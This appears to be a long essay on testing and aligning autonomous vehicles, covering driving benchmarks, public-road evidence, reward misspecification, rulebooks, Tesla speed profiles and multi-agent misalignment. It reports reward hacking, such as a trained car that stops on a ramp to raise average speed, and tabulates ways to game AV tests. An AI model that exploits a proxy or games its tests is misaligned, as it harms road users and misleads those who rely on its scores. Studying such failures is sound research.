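A benchmark is a standard set of test scenes with a formula for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare planners. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the score used in nuPlan, a popular benchmark. The score combines progress, safety, comfort and obedience to speed limits, but doesn't include the time other people lose. It falls to zero if the AV crashes, leaves the road or fails to make progress.

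Such scores can penalise courtesy. An AV that moves half out of its lane to let someone past loses marks for lane-keeping. *DriveJudge* (2026) has an AI model review the scores against camera images, and tells the model that the usual rules can be "too strict" on "courteous nudging".

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that existing benchmarks are also too easy. A planner that mostly follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 out of 100 on a common set of nuPlan scenes. Their alternative, BehaviorBench, includes 1,000 difficult scenes and 1,000 random ones from Waymo's published recordings. To find the difficult scenes, they gave each recording points for features such as crossing paths, near-collisions, braking and steering close to others, and the number of nearby vehicles. They halved the total if the driver didn't have to turn or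 change lanes.

In each scene, the planner drives one car among one of eight kinds of traffic. These include IDM drivers, drivers trained to imitate people, replayed recordings, and aggressive and cautious drivers. The score is:

(1 if the car reaches its goal, stays on the road and causes no collision, otherwise 0) × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment with the lane + 0.3 × closeness to the lane's centre)

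The researchers were especially interested in drivers trained by self-play. The table compares one of these with a rule-based planner in the difficult scenes:

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play driver caused a collision | Self-play driver reached its goal | Rule-based planner reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play drivers | 0.5% | 96.9% | 30.6% |
| IDM drivers | 4.0% | 80.2% | 24.8% |
| Drivers imitating people | 4.6% | 81.5% | 31.2% |
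| Cautious drivers | 5.1% | 69.6% | 8.7% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% | 21.2% |

The self-play driver almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but did so eight times as often among IDM drivers. It had apparently learned to rely on how its copies behave, like the simulated agents that learned to keep left or right. The gap remained even after 100 billion simulated steps of training.

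Replay can't test negotiation because recorded traffic can't respond, and the replay result partly reflects this. But a recorded driver behaves like an inattentive one, so a high collision rate suggests that a planner depends on other people to make room.

The rule-based planner reached its goal least often in cautious traffic, because yielding drivers blocked its way and it couldn't change lanes to get around them. The imitation-trained driver caused collisions in 35.7% of scenes with cautious traffic, compared with 4.3% when the other drivers were also imitation-trained. A planner tested only among assertive drivers may therefore cope badly with cautious ones. Distelzweig and colleagues got higher scores in most of their tests by using the rule-based planner by default and switching to the self-play driver when the rules offered no way forward.

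BehaviorBench covers much more interaction than older benchmarks, but its score doesn't count the burden an AV puts on other road users. An AV can make three drivers brake hard and still get full marks if it reaches its goal smoothly in the centre of its lane, while one that lets everybody else go first and runs out of time gets zero. If an AV stops abruptly and the car behind hits it, the collision doesn't normally count against it. The simulation also lacks traffic lights and stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements, so it can't test whether an AV respects right of way or waits fairly for someone at a crosswalk.

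SocioDrive-Bench, which Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, introduced, focuses on how drivers affect one another. It consists of 20,000 video clips, 80% from real driving and 20% from a simulator, which supplies crashes and other dangerous events. The researchers searched for three kinds of interaction:

- **The AV puts pressure on someone.** For example, it cuts in less than 15 metres ahead of another car, which then brakes or comes suddenly closer to a collision.
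- **Someone puts pressure on the AV.** For example, a car cuts in and the AV brakes hard.
- **Neither clearly has priority.** For example, two cars meet in a narrow passage, or a car creeps forward at a junction for more than 2 seconds.

AI models then described the interaction in each clip. The researchers used the clips to train and test CausalDrive, software that generates video of how a scene would continue. To test it, they had the AV force its way in and counted how often other drivers slowed down to let it in. Replayed drivers never yielded. Drivers generated by an earlier system, Vista, yielded 12.5% of the time, and CausalDrive's drivers yielded 82% of the time when the researchers asked for a "polite" scene.

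This test evaluates the simulated drivers around the AV. The AV forces its way in every time, and the score rises when they yield. A higher yielding rate is more realistic only if real drivers yield that often, which the score doesn't measure. The choice of clips may also distort the result, since a driver who slowed gently to let the AV in might not have met the threshold for inclusion. SocioDrive-Bench could still help test an AV's own conduct if researchers ran the AV among the benchmark's generated drivers, both polite and aggressive, and scored how much it inconvenienced them.

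### Evidence from public roads

Connected Automated Driving's *Driving behaviour*, a European guide to evaluating AVs, recommends simulation for dangerous situations and near-capacity traffic, but warns that testers must check how well the simulation matches real driving. It also recommends studying how an AV and nearby road users affect each other. Logs from public roads can supply evidence of these effects, because the people recorded are making real trips and can get hurt.

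Logs don't show what would have happened if a human had been driving. Suppose cars at a side road wait 9 seconds on average when an AV comes along the main road. That could mean the AV is inconsiderate or that the road is busy. A tester would have to compare that wait with the wait for human-driven cars on the same road at the same time of day, as Alhuraish and colleagues did for cut-ins, and even then other differences between the cars could affect the result.

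Testing an AV for fairness requires many encounters, because a single refusal to stop can't reveal a pattern. Suppose an AV stops for 60% of pedestrians in one group and 40% in another. A test with about 95 people from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 60% and 55%, the same chance would require about 1,500 people from each group. Staged crossings, like those that revealed racial bias among human drivers, can detect a large difference, but detecting a small one would probably require logs from a whole fleet. Outside testers would usually have to get those logs from the company that owns the fleet.

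A company that knows how testers will score its AVs can also improve the score without improving the driving:

| Quality | Measure | Suitable test | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Time until one party clearly goes, and how often both stop or both start | Human participants, and meetings between different companies' AVs | Yield immediately every time, at the passengers' expense |
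| Negotiation | Share of the avoiding each party does, compared with who had priority | Reactive simulation with varied drivers, then human participants | Push in before the measurement starts, then get credit for backing off |
| Courtesy | Delay and hard braking imposed on others, and their sense of safety | Human participants who don't know which cars are AVs | Make many people brake just below the "hard" threshold |
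| Fairness | Waiting times and yielding rates by group and place, and the longest wait | Staged crossings and fleet logs | Avoid the streets with the worst figures |
| Effect on traffic | Total delay and variation in speed, including vehicles far behind | Traffic simulation checked against roadside cameras | Measure only a stretch that ends before the queue |

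## What this shows about aligning machines with human values

A company can game a test of its AVs deliberately, but driving software can also exploit a badly chosen measure without anyone intending it. Preventing this is part of alignment, which means getting a machine to pursue what people want or ought to want. Designers have to specify a goal so that the machine does what they meant. They also have to decide whose goal it should be, because an AV could follow its owner's wishes perfectly and still force its way past everyone else on the road.

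People's wishes can also conflict with their values. A driver who is late for work may want the car to speed past a school while believing that no car should. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) favour values, which they define as judgements about what someone morally ought to do.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. Neural networks learned by trial and error to control the AVs' acceleration, while the IDM formula controlled the human-driven cars. The researchers wanted short commutes with little acceleration. In one version, they replaced commute time in the reward function with average speed. Apart from the acceleration term, the two rewards were:

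intended reward = −(average commute time of all cars)

proxy reward = average speed of all cars

A proxy is a measure that stands in for the real goal. In this case, the proxy was average speed. Small networks trained on it merged the AV normally, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the AV on the ramp and left it there, so its passengers and everyone behind them never arrived. Average speed still rose, because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging traffic.

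Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 cars are on the highway, an AV and one car behind it are on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the AV merges, all 22 cars travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If the AV stops, the highway cars travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed of the 22 cars rises to 22.7. That average holds as long as new cars replace those that leave the highway. But after ten minutes the two cars on the ramp are still waiting, so the average commute of the original 22 has reached 91 seconds and is still rising.

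Average speed had looked like a sound choice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a measure with ordinary behaviour in mind. They checked this on the ramp, using a network that imitated IDM drivers, and found that higher average speeds did go with shorter commutes. A trip's duration is its distance divided by its speed, so the two measures mostly agree while every car keeps moving. They diverge when a car stops, because one stopped car among 22 can lower the average speed by no more than its own share but can add unlimited time to commutes.

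Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards were negatively correlated in this simulation, which seems to contradict Laidlaw and colleagues. But the correlation depends on the driving used to calculate it, and Pan and colleagues used driving by the networks they were training, while Laidlaw and colleagues used human-like driving. A measure can therefore match the real goal in ordinary traffic and still be dangerous to maximise.

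Testing a weaker system first might not reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. In five cases, maximising the proxy gave worse results by the intended measure, and in four of those the change came suddenly as the networks grew. A designer who tested only a small network on the ramp would have seen it merge normally. The team also tried to detect bad networks automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted one. In the ramp example, three versions of the detector rated a bad network as more suspicious than a good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

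The AV on the ramp had a reward that covered every car on the road, and its own passengers were among those who lost most, so it was not selfish. Even the intended reward might not be fair, because it ignores how the delay is shared.

### What published rewards preferred to staying parked

Designers can find some mistakes in a reward function before training anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks and applied them to 19 publications in which driving software learned by trial and error. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions the researchers could test this way, seven scored the crash higher.

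It is easy to set the penalty for a crash too low. Suppose an AV earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 4 for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 4 = 1 point, while staying parked earns none. Raising the penalty to 100 points makes crashing halfway worse than staying parked, but the AV still comes out ahead if it drives more than 100 kilometres per crash. Police reports show one crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, and holding the AV to that rate would require a penalty of about 800,000 points.

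Knox and colleagues calculated the same break-even point for the nine published rewards. Even by the strictest, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

A low crash penalty can help during training, because a program that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is very high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

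At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as the results people want. A penalty for changing lanes discourages an AV from moving over for someone walking on the shoulder. All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards said they adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This catches obvious failures, but the reward may still fail in situations nobody tested.

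The audit covered research software, most of it tested only in simulation, so it doesn't show what robotaxi companies use. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concluded that researchers still paid too little attention to designing rewards, and that the same weaknesses affect planners whose formulas engineers write by hand.

### Learning the goal from people

A designer who can't write down the right reward could try to learn it from human driving, as Sadigh and colleagues did with inverse reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the right one, though their eight checks would catch some errors.

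Laidlaw and colleagues instead keep the flawed proxy but penalise the AV for getting into situations, and taking actions, that are rare in human-like driving. A second neural network learns to distinguish the two kinds of driving, and the AV loses more points the more confidently the network identifies the driving as the AV's. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the AV loses many points if it does.

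They also proved a limit on how far the proxy can mislead. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the real goal in human-like driving, and measure gains over that driving in standard deviations. Then:

gain in the real goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in the proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)]

*D* measures how unusual the AV's driving is. For each situation the AV gets into, the share of time it spends there is divided by the share a human-like driver spends there. *D* is the average of these ratios over the AV's driving, minus 1. If *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation, a *D* of 1 means the real goal has improved by at least half a standard deviation, but at a *D* of 4 the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. An AV that spent half its time stopped on a ramp, where human-like drivers spent 0.1% of theirs, would have a *D* of about 250. With *r* still at 0.8,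 its proxy score would have to rise by more than nine standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the real goal.

The penalty worked well in the ramp simulation:

| How the AV learned to drive | Commute penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximising average speed | 57,380 |
| Imitating human-like driving | 2,280 |
| Maximising average speed, with a penalty for unusual driving | 1,150 |
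| Minimising commute time directly | 930 |

These results depend on how heavily the reward penalizes unusual driving. With a quarter of the best weight, the commute penalty was 54,350, almost as bad as with no weight. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best weight by measuring commute times, but a designer who needs a proxy may be unable to measure them. Their "human" drivers also followed the IDM formula. An AV that stayed close to how real people drive would tend to keep their faults, including their bias in which pedestrians they stop for at crosswalks.

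Another approach is to ask people what they prefer. Chatbot developers show people pairs of answers, train a reward model on their choices and then train the chatbot to score well on it. An AV developer could do the same with pairs of driving clips. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which is not about driving, describes the weakness of such rewards with a simple formula:

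learned reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × irrelevant feature

The irrelevant feature is something people happened to favour in their choices, and α is the weight on what they really accept. Suppose people watch clips filmed from the passenger seat and tend to favour smooth rides. If α is 0.7, smoothness gets the remaining weight of 0.3. With each quality scored from 0 to 1, an AV that brakes to let someone in scores 0.9 for acceptability and 0.3 for smoothness, which gives a reward of 0.72. One that pushes through without braking scores 0.65 for acceptability and 1 for smoothness, which gives about 0.76. A planner trained on this reward would push through. Filming some clips from the other driver's seat would help, but the developer would have to realise that the passenger's view was the problem.

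### Ranking rules and looking for conflicts

Designers can also write the goal as a rulebook, a list of rules in order of importance. A planner compares two paths by the highest rule first and looks at the next rule only if they tie. Suppose the list is:

1. Do not injure anyone.
2. Do not block a lane when you could move.
3. Keep traffic moving quickly.
4. Get the passenger there sooner.

Under a ranked list, the AV on the ramp would have to merge as soon as it safely could, however much faster the highway would flow without it. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh anything else. A ranked list is also easier for the public to discuss than a set of weights, and a country could change the order without fitting a new formula to people's preferences.

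A strict ranking has the opposite problem, because the lower rules matter only in a tie. Suppose one path carries an injury risk of 1 in a million, and another carries 0.9 in a million but delays ten people by a minute. A planner that follows the ranking exactly will always choose the delay. Real paths almost never carry identical risks, so the planner might never reach the third rule. Designers can treat small differences in risk as ties, but they have to decide how small a difference counts, which is much like choosing a weight. Someone must also think to include the second rule before an AV blocks a ramp.

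*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such gaps early. It defines a conflict as a situation in which an AV, given what it believes, has no option that clearly serves its goals better than the others. One example is two vehicles meeting where the road narrows. Conflicts can also arise between values, as when a truck slows down to let a faster one overtake, although no rule requires it and doing so delays its own delivery.

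Their method begins with a rough guess at what people value and a simple model of each road user's goals, beliefs and possible actions. Developers use software to search the model for conflicts, show the results to the people affected, and revise the model after hearing from them. For example, an AV might pass cyclists at a legal distance that it calculates is safe but they find intimidating. Shown this scenario in different conditions, cyclists might explain that noise and splashing water matter as well as distance, and developers would probably not have thought to include splashing in a reward function.

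Rakow and colleagues also want developers to specify which values take priority under which conditions, and when an AV must hand the decision to someone else. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and a remote operator might not answer before the encounter ends. The proposal leaves open how often an AV may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One suggestion is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A quota would be easy to check, but an AV could meet it by being considerate only where that required no sacrifice. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't test whether AVs developed this way behave better.

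The four approaches can work together. Rules could set limits on what an AV may do, recordings and stated preferences could guide its choices within those limits, and a search for conflicts could show where the rules are incomplete. But someone must still choose which drivers' recordings to use, which people to ask, how to order the rules and which stakeholders to include.

### Whose goal should an AV pursue?

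Suppose an AV approaches a freeway exit where 30 cars are queuing. Its passenger waits 90 seconds if it joins at the back, but only 5 if it drives to the front and waits for someone to let it in. Cutting in delays each of the 30 queuing drivers by 3 seconds and each of 20 cars behind the AV in the through lane by 5 seconds, so the passenger saves 85 seconds while other people lose a total of 190.

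The passenger gains if the AV cuts into the exit queue, though this would embarrass some passengers. The other road users want the AV to join at the back. Unless it expects fines or complaints, the manufacturer may side with the passenger, who can choose a faster service next time. The public, including people nowhere near the exit, benefits from less total delay, fewer crashes and a queue that people continue to respect.

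Knox and colleagues list an even wider set of stakeholders, including regulators, local residents and taxi companies, and find no established way to measure how well a reward function serves them. They suggest converting every effect into money so that designers can add the effects up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small risks of death, using a value of $11.6 million per life in 2020. But if designers priced delay by what people would pay to avoid it, a minute of a rich passenger's time would count for more than a minute of a poor passenger's, which was also the main objection to auctions at junctions.

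According to van Lier and colleagues, any attempt to give a machine human values raises the question of who may legitimately choose them, since not everyone can take part. People also disagree about which values to include, their values change over time, and engineers may fail to encode them fully. They conclude that perfect alignment is impossible and that developers should instead aim for misalignment that society can accept because the remaining risk of harm is limited, justified and open to reassessment. An AV that sometimes makes a driver at a side road wait 10 seconds too long might meet this standard, but an AV that blocks ambulances would not.

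### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla already lets drivers choose how assertive their cars are. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and intervene if necessary, so a car using it is not an AV in the sense used here. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles in its manual for the Model S:

| Profile | What the car does |
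|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and rarely changes lanes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than in Hurry and changes lanes more often still |

Only the description of the Sloth profile mentions the speed limit. Release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* say that a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed and that the driver is always responsible for the car's speed.

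In October 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode after social media reports that cars using it could exceed speed limits. NHTSA said the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*). Tesla had reposted a message recommending the mode to people who were running late.

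The driver doesn't fully control the setting, however. Tesla decides what each profile means and can change it in a software update. Drivers could once set their own maximum speed, but *车主诉求被拒！特斯拉砍掉FSD最高速度设置* (快科技, 2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, refused to bring this option back and called it an "anti-pattern", meaning a bad design. A driver who wants to match the flow of traffic but never exceed 65 mph can no longer set the car to do this. The driver is still responsible for how the car behaves, and the people it overtakes have no say in it.

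They can influence it only through public authorities. In September 2026, before discussions on approving FSD across the EU, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, urged the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that one of them is already illegal. The available profiles also vary by country. When Tesla released a new version in Australia in June 2026, The Driven found that it offered four profiles, not including Mad Max.

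Regulators can't hold a driver responsible for how a robotaxi drives. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition that claims robotaxis in a fleet of around 1,000 vehicles speed in school zones. The claims are still allegations, but if they are true, the company's software chose those speeds.

### Choosing for one car or for every car

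People may choose a considerate setting more readily before a trip than during it, because they aren't yet stuck behind a slow driver. Tesla's design does little to encourage choosing in advance. Drivers can change the profile with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel while the car is moving, and the car keeps the last choice for the next trip. Someone who selects the Mad Max profile because they are late will therefore start the next trip in it, even with time to spare.

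It matters even more whether people are choosing for themselves or for everybody. In the earlier example, letting someone in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 8. Suppose each person is equally often the one asking and the one being asked:

| What a person's own car does | Average gain if other cars let people in | Average gain if other cars refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lets people in | 3 s | −1 s |
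| Refuses | 4 s | 0 s |

A selfish owner choosing for one car will pick "refuse", because refusing gains a second whatever the others do. The same owner choosing a single rule for every car will pick "let people in", because gaining 3 seconds is better than gaining none. If every AV did what its selfish owner wanted for that one car, no owner would gain the 3 seconds.

This counts against the claim that an AV aligned with its user is thereby aligned with society. The claim is more plausible if users care about other people. An owner with an SVO angle above about 14° would want the car to let people in even when no other car does, but many people are closer to 0°.

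Users are also pedestrians, and most want to obey the law, so a user-aligned AV behaves better than the table suggests. But when a speed limit restrains a car whose owner would rather go faster, society has aligned the car against the owner's wishes. An AV aligned with its user is aligned with society only insofar as the user wants what society wants or someone else has limited the user's choices.

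An AV that served only society would not work either. The car on the ramp raised the average speed at its passengers' expense, and nobody would knowingly ride in it. It would be better for public rules to settle how an AV treats other people and for users to choose what mainly affects them, such as the route, the temperature and how gently the car accelerates on an empty road. The boundary isn't always clear, since accelerating gently in a queue delays everyone behind. But a profile that makes the car change lanes more often and drive faster than the surrounding traffic is clearly a matter for public rules.

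### How well driving represents other AI

Researchers in cooperative AI study how AI systems can work with one another and with people when their goals differ. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment research often assumes that one system serves one person or group and learns their values once. When many systems interact, they adapt to one another, and the result can harm people even if each system does its job. Carichon and colleagues distinguish between completing a shared task, respecting each user's preferences, and respecting human values in general. For example, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company might agree on an efficient plan for earthquake aid that neglects the people in greatest need.

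Driving offers everyday versions of this problem. Two AVs linked by radio could agree on who goes first through a narrow street in a way that suits both their passengers but never leaves a gap for a cyclist. Rival companies' robotaxis have blocked one another, and simulated cars trained together have learned conventions that failed with outsiders. Testing whether one car obeys one user doesn't reveal such failures. Driving also involves millions of encounters with strangers who never agreed to take part and who change their behaviour in response, which most research on interacting AI systems lacks.

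But in several ways driving is unusually easy:

- **The goal is narrow.** An AV has to complete a trip, and van Lier and colleagues place systems that only find the best way to reach a goal someone else has set at the lower end of autonomy. An AI agent told to run a business has to choose many goals of its own.
- **The law is dense.** Signs, markings and traffic codes settle most encounters in advance. Few other activities have a written rule for who goes first.
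- **Feedback is quick.** A stand-off is visible within seconds, and a driver who objects can honk. Bad financial advice may take years to show.
- **Deception has limited scope.** An AV can bluff about whether it will stop, but everyone can see where it is, and the bluff ends when the cars meet. An agent negotiating a contract can hide what it knows indefinitely.

Success on the road would therefore be weak evidence that the same methods would work for more general AI. Failure would be more informative if its cause isn't specific to traffic. Any system that maximises a proxy can miss the intended goal, and Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in their pandemic simulation. Users of any AI agent can also face the choice in the table above, where each does better by telling their own agent to be selfish.

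Other failures may not carry over to software agents. An AV often has only a few seconds to reach an understanding with a stranger, and must do it through the movements of a heavy vehicle, while most software agents can exchange messages at length. An agent that can explain itself should cause fewer of the misunderstandings that Brown filmed at four-way stops, if it has a reason to tell the truth.
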